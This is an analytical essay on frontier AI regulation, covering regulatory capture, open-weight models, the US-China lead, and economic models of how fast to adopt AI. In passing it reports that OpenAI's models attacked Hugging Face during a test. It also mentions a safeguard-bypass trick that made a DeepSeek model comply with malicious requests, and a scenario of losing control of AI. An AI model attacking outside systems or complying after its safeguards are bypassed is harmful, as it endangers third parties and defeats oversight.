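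One drawback of thresholds is that some companies stay small to remain below them, as the French labour rules show. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* cites similar evidence from the United States and Italy. Revenue thresholds are unlikely to have much of this effect in frontier AI, because few companies would turn down hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue to avoid publishing a safety framework. A computing threshold is more of a concern, because a young company may need to train a very large model before it has much revenue.

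Defenders of regulation also point out that most large developers have opposed binding rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought SB 1047, and Anthropic was the only major AI company that publicly supported SB 53, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture*. If these laws had protected large companies from competition, more of those companies should have wanted them. But both bills targeted the largest developers, so they offered them little protection from smaller rivals. The companies' opposition doesn't show how they would respond to a licence that every new challenger also had to obtain.

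### Open models

Rules on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could concentrate power more than any paperwork requirement. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, just as nobody can build a computer that can't be used for blackmail. In his view, a government that insists on such a guarantee must therefore stop people from holding the model itself and let them use only a restricted service such as ChatGPT. The few people with full access would then have a great advantage over everyone else and could use the model to build better ones. Howard expects that criminals and hostile governments would try to steal the model, while honest outsiders would remain without full access.

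Howard would regulate risky uses and require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. He also expects open models to improve safety, because more experts can study them and prepare defences.

One step in Howard's argument looks weaker after the incidents of 2026. He wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does no damage until someone uses it. But OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them, so rules on customers' use would not have covered that attack.

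His warning about concentration has held up better. In July 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete fiercely for customers, were both warning officials about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Amodei argues that developers who have released a model's weights can no longer withdraw access or repair its safeguards. He is right, but the argument also serves his company's commercial interests, because it sells access to closed models. A rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would cost OpenAI little, but no developer of an open-weight model could comply with it. Such a rule would be an extreme case of the product standard that Salop and Scheffman described.

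The rule might still be worth having for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. For weaker models, it would remove cheap competitors and make research harder. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research". Large companies keep some advantage even when models are open because, as Amodei points out, running them still takes a lot of computing power.

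### Whether governments would regulate well

Even a government that resisted the companies might regulate badly. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argues that officials have strong incentives to think in the short term, compete with other countries' armed forces and reward well-organised groups. Most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall on foreigners and future generations, who cannot vote in the next election. He therefore expects governments to restrict useful civilian AI while building dangerous military systems, as they did with nuclear technology.

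Maxwell Tabarrok also warns that a successful safety campaign can lead to the opposite of what its supporters wanted. In 1970, American environmentalists won a law that requires agencies to review the environmental effects of projects. By his account, the law now exempts some oil and gas projects but delays solar and wind farms. He thinks a system of permits for AI models could go wrong in the same way.

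Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, replied that supporters of regulation already know it often fails, but think that a world without any rules on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) is in even more danger. He compared regulation to risky surgery on a patient who will probably die without it.

Another participant, Richard Ngo, distrusted this reasoning. He argued that drastic action based on mistaken pessimism could ruin a situation that would otherwise have turned out well. The surgery comparison therefore depends on how likely catastrophe is, and people who think it unlikely have good reason to accept fewer side effects.

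Tabarrok's argument about incentives does not clearly support leaving companies alone. A government that ignores foreigners and future generations will also tend to do too little about global risks, as people who fear under-regulation expect. His claim that no government would seriously consider rules against misaligned AI also looks wrong now, because American senators were discussing a power to block unsafe models by September 2026.

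Kokotajlo wants only some kinds of regulation. He thought a system of official tests and safeguards could easily end up exempting the large companies that most needed to slow down, and said disappointment about this was part of why he left OpenAI. At a minimum, he proposed that developers tell the public what their internal systems can do, what goals and limits those systems are supposed to have, and why anyone should believe it. He also liked the idea of a complete pause, partly because a simple rule is harder for companies to bend, but he did not expect one.

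### The government as a danger

Matthew Barnett, who took part in the same discussion, said he opposed very strong controls on AI partly because of the risk of totalitarianism. The concern is that to stop all dangerous AI development, a government would need to know who has powerful chips and what they do with them. Howard quotes the researcher Yo Shavit, who warned that complete enforcement through hardware would require policing citizens' personal computers. A government with that much information, and the only legal access to the strongest models, would be hard to remove.

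Other participants thought AI itself made totalitarianism more likely. Wei Dai, whose parents had lived under a totalitarian government, supported a pause partly to gain time to prevent that outcome. Kokotajlo expected some kinds of regulation to reduce the danger.

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon offers a partial test. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts, alleging illegal retaliation.

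The courts gave Anthropic uneven protection. On 26 March a federal judge in California blocked the wider ban, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington left the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label in place, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). At a hearing in May, two of the three appeal judges doubted that a court could second-guess Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic won again in the California case in August, but the Pentagon still classed the company as a supply chain risk in early September, according to the OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026).

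The Pentagon did all this without a law on frontier AI, using its power as a customer and its authority over national security, so leaving AI unregulated does not protect a company from the state. But the damage was limited. In April the rulings kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts, but other agencies could still buy Claude, and defence contractors could use it in their other work, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August, according to Bloomberg figures that Kahn cites. If the company had needed a licence for each model, an administration that wanted to punish it could have threatened all its sales.

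The export restrictions of June 2026 came closer to that. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, ten days after Trump signed an order stating that it created no compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including those it employed, access to two of its models. Officials again relied on an existing power.

Some regulation would weaken the state. If Congress banned the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon could not demand it, and citizens would not have to depend on a company to refuse. Such a law would also address the objection that a private company should not set limits for an elected government.

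### Which rules are easiest to capture

Licensing is the form of regulation most open to abuse. It lets officials control who may enter the market, and Stigler thought this control was what industries wanted most. A slow licensing decision also hurts a new company more than an established one. Licensing also lets a government punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety.

Standards written by industry carry a different risk. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that leading companies promote their own practices as "best practices", knowing that rivals with other designs or less money will struggle to follow them. His example is California's privacy law of 2018, which legislators passed in a hurry to prevent a public vote on a stricter law, using some wording from lobbyists. He concludes that courts should apply general law instead. But in his example, the lobbyists mainly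 secured a weaker law than voters might have passed, so industry influence can lead to too little regulation as easily as too much. Demis Hassabis's proposed industry-funded body for reviewing models would face the same danger, even with government oversight.

Disclosure rules are harder for companies to capture because they don't let anyone keep a competitor out, and journalists and rivals can check what a company publishes. Companies can still lobby for narrow definitions or withhold too much as trade secrets. Outside audits make that harder if the auditor doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. But even under Illinois's independence rules, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, who may want to be hired again. A public body could assign auditors instead.

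Neither disclosure nor an audit can stop a dangerous release, however. If a legislature decides that the government needs the power to block releases, it can limit opportunities for abuse by applying that power only to the most capable models, listing the grounds for refusal and setting a short deadline for the decision. A company should also be able to appeal to a court that is allowed to examine the evidence. Two of the judges in Anthropic's case doubted that they could do so.

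## Whether regulation would hand the lead to China

Even a fair and well-run American licensing system would not restrict Chinese developers. Many American politicians and companies therefore oppose strict rules on national security grounds. They argue that such rules would slow American developers and let Chinese developers catch up, and that losing the lead would do more harm than the rules would prevent.

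Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the United States should beat China by innovating faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google wrote that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, collects these statements in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). OpenAI and Google wanted relief from state laws, but the argument that regulation would hand the lead to China could still be right.

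Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes in detail what the United States might lose. In April 2026 the company gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had a comparable defence. Anthropic also fears that AI could replace the human enforcers authoritarian governments now need for surveillance and repression.

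Abiri identifies three premises behind the case for deregulation, and rejects them all.

1. A lead gained through speed lasts.
2. Rules slow development enough to matter.
3. Reaching the frontier first makes a country safer, even after counting the dangers of fast and lightly regulated development.

### How long a lead lasts

Abiri's main evidence against the first premise is out of date. Stanford's annual AI Index reports that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still describes the gap as almost completely closed, and The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7 percent.

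The gap is much larger on harder tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing office, compared several models in spring 2026. The table gives some scores from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026).

| Test | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
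| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

The models tie on the mathematics contest because both score close to full marks, so that test can't show which is better. Across all the tests, GPT-5.5 had roughly 12 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. The office concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report implied about two. The office is charged with advancing American leadership, so it has an interest in the result, but it chose its tests before seeing the scores. The research group Epoch AI also found an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

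The gap was probably narrower by late 2026, at least for some abilities. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked third on a general index of model ability (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). But it scored only 32.2 percent in a British and American government test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October and performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new hacking tests (UK AI Security Institute, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). In December it still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on the general index (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*,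 2026).

Abiri is right that rivals match a particular American model within months, but a country that stays seven months ahead has a lasting lead, and according to Epoch AI every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The evidence is stronger against the idea that the United States can win first and regulate later, because after more than three years the lead hasn't grown large enough for those who fear China to consider regulation safe.

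### Chips and copied answers

The American lead depends heavily on computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Cottier and Bye based their estimate on Huawei's chip sales and on how much power the site's buildings could use, which they worked out from satellite images of the cooling equipment.

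Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia soon. It will produce only about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). A shortage of high-speed memory limits its output. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times the Chinese supply of this memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because demand in China already exceeds what it can make, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

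Chinese developers use Huawei's chips more readily to run finished models than to train new ones. In December 2026, DeepSeek said the chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. But Epoch AI expects developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented.

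Chinese companies can often get access to advanced chips by renting them abroad. American law restricts the sale of these chips to China but not their use over the internet, so Alibaba and ByteDance train models in data centres in Southeast Asia, according to press reports that Anthropic cites. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report on Chinese use of foreign cloud services, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100 chips in 2026, about 12 times the capacity of the Huawei site in Cottier and Bye's study.

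Chinese companies also train models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. Anthropic says they do this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and calls it industrial espionage. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

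This dispute affects how much a delay would shrink the American lead. Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind and a rule delays American models by two months. If Chinese developers made all their progress independently, the lead would shrink to five months. If they could advance only by copying, it would stay at seven, because the rule would delay them too. If half their progress depended on copying, it would shrink to six. Faster American progress would also give Chinese developers more to copy.

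### What China requires of its own companies

China regulates its AI developers too. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to register their algorithms, pass a security assessment and keep their models' answers in line with "core socialist values". Rules adopted in 2022 also require labels on synthetic content such as fabricated video. The government relaxed its 2023 rules before they took effect, dropping a plan to license all such services in advance and an accuracy requirement that no developer could have met.

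The first companies to apply faced long waits. Baidu held back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators assessed it. Eleven companies had approval within a month of the rules taking effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Abiri cites Baidu's delay as evidence that China regulates strictly, and the later approvals as evidence that regulation needn't be slow. Both could be true if officials became faster with practice. But his main evidence that most leading models won approval "within weeks" is the number of approved services, which doesn't show how long each company waited.

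These rules did not stop Chinese developers from staying within a year or so of the American frontier. The rules may have slowed them somewhat, but the shortage of chips makes a small delay hard to detect. Because the rules apply to services for the public, a company can keep training its next model while it waits to release the current one.

China is stricter about political speech than about catastrophic risk. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. A strict American safety law could therefore impose costs that Chinese rivals avoid, even though both countries regulate AI.

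### Whether rules slow developers much

Abiri's case against the second premise often relies on the wrong comparison. He cites a British scheme in which financial companies tested products under supervision and reached the market 40 percent faster. That figure is relative to the regulator's normal approval process, so it doesn't show that the companies were faster than they would have been with no approval process. His figures on faster American drug reviews have the same problem, since drug companies still have to wait for a review.

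Some of his evidence isn't about AI regulation. As "early data from AI-specific regulation," he first cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors said clear rules would do most to help the market for digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies. He also credits good governance with speeding up IBM's data checks, but IBM adopted those governance standards itself.

Abiri relies most on environmental rules, citing a review of 58 studies and crediting California's zero-emission mandate with creating the conditions for Tesla. As with the Porter hypothesis generally, the comparison works only for certain rules. California could measure a car's exhaust, so manufacturers knew what to build and customers had to buy something that met the standard. There is no agreed way to measure whether a frontier model is safe, so a similar mandate for AI would give developers no clear target.

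Abiri's conclusion that the trade-off is "largely illusory" therefore goes too far. He makes a stronger case that the design of a rule matters more than whether one exists. That point also applies to the companies' argument, since OpenAI's and Google's warnings about competitiveness don't show that a duty to publish a safety framework would slow anyone down.

### Whether a faster race makes a country safer

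Some of Abiri's evidence on the third premise is weak too. He says the weights of Meta's Llama 3 leaked within days, but the article he cites is from March 2023 and describes the leak of an earlier model. He mentions an "Orca-2025 incident" without giving a source. His account of how a race could end in war draws on *AI 2027*, an imagined scenario, which can illustrate a danger but not show how likely it is.

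His strongest point is that dangerous abilities spread. A government that hurries its own developers may soon face enemies with the same abilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so Moonshot cannot recall it. But this spread also limits what national regulation can achieve. If the United States had blocked the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June, people could still have downloaded a model with similar hacking ability by November.

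Even a lead of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month with access to Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. Abiri underestimates this benefit when he treats a short lead as hardly worth having. But the benefit came from building the model early and then restricting its release, so it supports fast research but not a hurried launch. A rule that gave defenders access before the public got it could make the same lead more useful.

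Anthropic, which wants the United States to stay ahead, accepts part of Abiri's warning about racing. It says that a close contest would press developers to skip safety work, much as competition between companies does, and make governments reluctant to regulate. It proposes widening the American lead through tighter controls on chips and action against distillation, and doesn't ask for lighter safety rules. The measures it proposes would also hold back its Chinese competitors, so it has an interest in recommending them.

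### Which rules could cost the lead

The table shows how different rules would affect a seven-month lead over China. The losses shown are roughly the largest to expect, because they are calculated on the assumption that China does not adopt the same rule and that Chinese developers make all their progress independently.

| American rule | Effect on a seven-month lead |
|---|---|
| Publishing safety frameworks, reporting incidents | Almost none, because training continues while staff write the documents |
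| A yearly independent audit | Very small, unless work has to stop for the auditor |
| Government testing for 30 days before release | The public gets each model up to a month later; the government does not |
| Rules that slow all research by 10 percent | A loss of 2.4 months after two years |
| A six-month halt to training | A loss of up to six months |
| Approval that takes 20 months | American customers would get models about a year behind China's |

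If a developer trains its next model while officials test the current one, a one-month delay before each release puts the whole schedule back by only a month in total, even after 12 releases. A halt to training sets a developer back more because it stops the next model too. But American models were still ahead in December despite OpenAI's pauses.

Safety work also uses computing power, but the United States has plenty to spare. Abiri, citing Lennart Heim of RAND, says it has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that this advantage matters more than small differences between models. If a law made every American developer monitor its models as heavily as OpenAI does, which would add a fifth to each developer's computing needs, the advantage would fall from ten times to just over eight.

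Rules on building data centres could do more to help China catch up than rules on AI models. For example, a county that refuses a data centre may help China more than a state that asks for incident reports. Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists grid capacity, permits and political opposition as threats to the American lead in computing. China has more energy available, and Time says this advantage could become critical if China gets more chips.

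Chip sales could matter even more. If the United States exported 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic thinks that closing the gaps in chip controls and curbing distillation could extend the American lead to between 12 and 24 months. The lower end of the company's forecast is more plausible, given how little the gap has changed since 2023. Even a 12-month lead would survive a six-month pause. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes both extending the lead and requiring more transparency, partly because a longer lead would give the government more time to manage the risks.

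## Comparing the cost of the two errors

Taking extra time to manage risks means people go without a useful technology while they wait. Economists compare that loss with the harm from moving too fast by imagining a planner who decides how quickly a society adopts a new technology. The planner doesn't know at first whether the technology is dangerous, but gradually finds out. The best speed depends mainly on how the planner learns and on whether people can stop using the technology if it turns out badly.

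### Waiting for bad news

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, set up the problem in four steps.

1. An economy has many sectors. Each can use an old technology, which improves by 2 percent a year, or a new one, which improves faster.
2. The new technology has a 20 percent chance of leading to a disaster, in which people discover that it has many harmful uses. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average.
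3. After a disaster, each sector still using the new technology does damage every year worth one to five times its output. The planner would then go back to the old technology, but half of the sectors that adopted the new one cannot. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which may be unable to give up ChatGPT even if it turns out to harm learning.
4. Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident. The estimated chance of disaster falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40.

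The planner lets a sector adopt the new technology once the gain from a year's use exceeds the expected loss:

*N* − *O* > *p* × [*O*/(*r* − *o*) + (*d* − 1)*N*/(*r* − *n*)]

Here *N* and *O* are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, and *n* and *o* are the rates at which those technologies improve. The chance that a disaster strikes this year and traps the sector is *p*, the damage as a multiple of output is *d*, and the planner's discount rate is *r*, 4 percent a year. The bracket is the total loss if the sector is trapped, which is the old output it gives up forever plus the damage it does forever beyond what it produces.

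One example is a sector with damage of twice its output and a new technology that improves by 2.6 percent a year. In year 20, the new technology would gain 0.13 units for every unit the old one produces, but the expected loss is 0.27, so the sector should wait. By year 30, the gain has risen to 0.20 and the expected loss has fallen to 0.18, so the sector should switch.

If the technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead, the gain in year 30 is much larger, at 0.72. But the expected loss is 1.20, so the sector should still wait. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and damage that grows by 3.8 percent a year hardly shrinks when the planner discounts it by 4 percent. A short delay also matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The table shows the share of sectors that should be using the new technology under this rule.

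| Year | Improves 2.6% a year | Improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Faster improvement justifies slower adoption only in the later years, and only because a disaster would do great damage. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement would justify faster adoption if a disaster's damage in a sector were smaller than the technology's output there.

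The very slow pace also depends on assuming that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting sacrifices almost no output at first. If it produced 65 percent more from the start, about 17 percent of sectors should use it immediately. The figures in the table are therefore a poor guide to how many decades a government should wait for AI, but the reasoning behind them applies more widely.

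In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. In one example, the damage in a sector is four times its output, but a company there bears damage worth only twice its output. With the slower technology, the company would adopt in about year 29, although society would be better off if it waited until about year 40. Companies may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the platform might be among the first to use it.

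A tax equal to the damage each company ignores would correct both problems, but a government would need a different tax for every sector. Acemoglu and Lensman instead suggest keeping the new technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, and letting the other sectors use it freely. This approach resembles the EU's list of high-risk uses more than California's duties on developers.

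### Learning by using the technology

The planner in that model learns at the same speed even if nobody uses the technology. Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) and replies that people often discover harms only through use. If so, delaying adoption also delays the discovery of harms.

His model has two periods. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period. If the technology is harmful, it also does damage of 4, for a net loss of 3. The planner counts the second period at 0.9 of its value. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of people using it, so releasing it to 60 percent of people gives a 60 percent chance of exposing the harm.

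Suppose first that adoption is reversible and that the chance of harm is *m*. Full adoption then has an expected payoff of 1 − 4*m* in the first period. It also reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful, so the planner continues only if it is safe. This adds 0.9 × (1 − *m*) to the expected payoff, for a total of 1.9 − 4.9*m*.

At a 20 percent chance of harm, adopting fully now is worth 0.92. Waiting one period would teach the planner nothing and reduce that value to 0.18. At 30 percent, full adoption has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period, but the 70 percent chance that the technology is safe adds 0.63 in the second. The total is 0.43, whereas never adopting is worth nothing, so the planner should accept the expected loss now to learn whether the technology is safe.

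If adoption is irreversible, everyone who adopts in the first period is stuck with the technology. When a share *x* adopts at first and the rest follow if no harm appears, the expected payoff is:

(1 − 4*m*)(0.9 + *x*) + 2.7*mx*(1 − *x*)

The first part is what the planner would expect without learning anything. The second is the value of learning. With probability *mx* the harm exists and is discovered, and the 1 − *x* who have not yet adopted avoid a net loss of 3, or 2.7 after discounting. Learning has no value if nobody adopts, because the harm stays hidden, or if everybody adopts, because no one is left to warn.

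At a 20 percent chance of harm, the best first step is to let about 69 percent of people adopt. This has an expected value of 0.43, compared with 0.38 for full adoption and 0.18 for waiting. At a 30 percent chance, even the best partial adoption, by about 38 percent of people, has an expected loss of 0.07, so the planner should not allow any adoption.

| Chance of harm | Best first step if reversible | Payoff | Best first step if irreversible | Payoff |
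|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full adoption | 1.41 | Full adoption | 1.14 |
| 20% | Full adoption | 0.92 | 69% adoption | 0.43 |
| 30% | Full adoption | 0.43 | None | 0 |
| 40% | None | 0 | None | 0 |

With these payoffs, full adoption is worthwhile up to a 38.8 percent chance of harm if adoption is reversible. If it is irreversible, full adoption is best up to 14.9 percent, partial adoption from there to 28.6 percent, and no adoption above that. Two of the formulas in Gans's January 2024 draft give different limits. The one for reversible adoption gives 61 percent because it has a minus sign where the payoffs require a plus. The one for partial adoption gives 33 percent because it accounts for whether expanding in the second period would be worthwhile, but not whether the whole plan is better than doing nothing. Correcting the formulas narrows the range in which adoption is worthwhile but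 doesn't change his main conclusion that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, especially when people can reverse it. The abstract of the published version (Gans 2025, *Economic Policy*) repeats this conclusion.

Suppose, in the same example, that the chance of harm is 30 percent and the planner must choose between full adoption and none. If the planner forbids a technology that people could have given up, society loses an expected gain of 0.43. If the planner allows full adoption of a technology that people can't give up, the expected loss is 0.38. These losses are nearly equal, so full adoption is the better choice as long as the chance that it is irreversible is below about 53 percent.

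A good test could be better than either choice. If the chance of harm is 30 percent and a trial with very few users would always expose it, the planner could wait one period and adopt the technology only if it was safe. The payoff would be 0.63, compared with 0.43 from immediate release, even if that release is reversible. The trial would remain the better choice as long as it caught at least about 75 percent of harmful technologies. But some harms appear only at scale. Gans points out that a trial may miss how people change their behaviour once everyone uses a product, as students might if AI could write all their essays.

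In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose trials of this kind. In their model, a regulator either allows a release or first requires a test with a limited group of users, then uses the results to decide whether to allow a wider release. They regard Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real example, although the company chose that restriction itself.

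### Growth and extinction

Gans's planner can lose heavily in the first period and still choose again in the second, which would be impossible after extinction. Gans is mainly concerned with other harms, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, deals with extinction directly. Jones's planner decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone in any given year.

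Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent annual chance of extinction, and a planner can end both by turning it off. Suppose also that people at first value a year of life at six times what they spend in it. This multiple rises as they get richer, because extra income matters less to them and survival matters more. The planner should turn AI off when the multiple reaches ten, because a 10 percent rise in income is then worth as much as avoiding a 1 percent chance of death.

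When the planner should stop the AI depends on how quickly extra income adds less to people's satisfaction. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, the planner should run the AI for 40 years. Incomes would rise 55-fold if humanity survived, but there would be a 33 percent chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much satisfaction as the one before, the planner should stop after four and a half years, with incomes up 57 percent and about a 4 percent chance of extinction. Two people who agreed about the technology could therefore differ by 35 years on when to stop it.

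### Lives lost to delay

Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI would help them live longer. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) starts from the 170,000 people who die every day and considers only the interests of people alive today. Like Kokotajlo on regulation, Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery on a dying patient.

His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choices are to launch superintelligence now or never, launching it raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97 percent.

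The choice is harder if the planner can wait, because safety research may reduce the risk while people continue to die. Under Bostrom's assumptions, if research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the planner should launch once it has fallen to about 19 percent. That takes eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent and more than nine years if it starts at 50 percent. If research cut the risk by only 1 percent a year, the planner should launch immediately in both cases, because waiting would achieve too little.

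This calculation overstates how many people would die during a short delay. To arrive at an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5 percent of people die every year from the start, but his figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. Most people now alive will die decades from now. With a constant death rate of 0.75 percent, the planner who starts from a 20 percent risk should wait about 11 years, until the risk has fallen to 6 percent, instead of eight months. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

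In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is usually to move quickly until an advanced system exists, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. Researchers could learn more then, with the real system to study. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth" and says that no particular policy follows from it. This approach would suit neither side completely, since it supports delaying release but not slowing research.

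Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. Counting them would make a small reduction in risk worth a much longer delay. Bostrom acknowledges this omission and leaves it for later work. Häggström also thinks most people would refuse a large chance of extinction in return for a life of a thousand years, and that nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The objection about consent would apply even if Bostrom's arithmetic were right.

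All these results depend on how much a delay improves safety. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its computing power between serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research. His scenario uses guesses by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the developer takes 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that outdoes top experts at virtually every mental task, with a 75 percent chance of permanently losing control of it.

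Gan's alternative is to put all computing power into safety research first, then follow the same development path up to a year late. Because the developer's computing power quadruples in a year, it would then need only an eighth of that power for research on stronger models, rather than half, and could put the rest into safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the developer's services over five years, including all of the value in the first two years.

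That looks like a good trade-off, but nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it were less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan could keep the risk under Gan's monthly limit and the delay under a year. A regulator would then have to accept either more risk or a longer delay.

### Which error is easier to undo

A legislature can repeal a bad law, but it may take a long time. Congress took 40 years, until 1978, to end the Civil Aeronautics Board's power to keep new airlines off the main routes. Most large airlines opposed the change because the rules protected them. New competitors appeared soon after the rules ended, so the error was reversible, but passengers never recovered what they had overpaid.

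Some rules are much easier to change than others. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties before they took effect. A rule is harder to remove once a company or an agency depends on it. Bostrom describes how a temporary pause could also become permanent if those in charge, and then their successors, prefer to wait a little longer each time it is due to end. An expiry date makes a rule easier to remove, because its supporters have to win the argument again to keep it.

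Whether anyone can recall a model depends on who holds its weights. In February 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to take them down but could not recall copies people had already saved. The leak did no catastrophic harm because the model was weak by today's standards, but a leak of a far more dangerous model would be just as permanent.

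Releasing a closed model, by contrast, is much closer to Gans's reversible case, provided nobody steals the weights and someone notices the harm in time. The Trump administration could cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable because the model ran on computers the company controlled.

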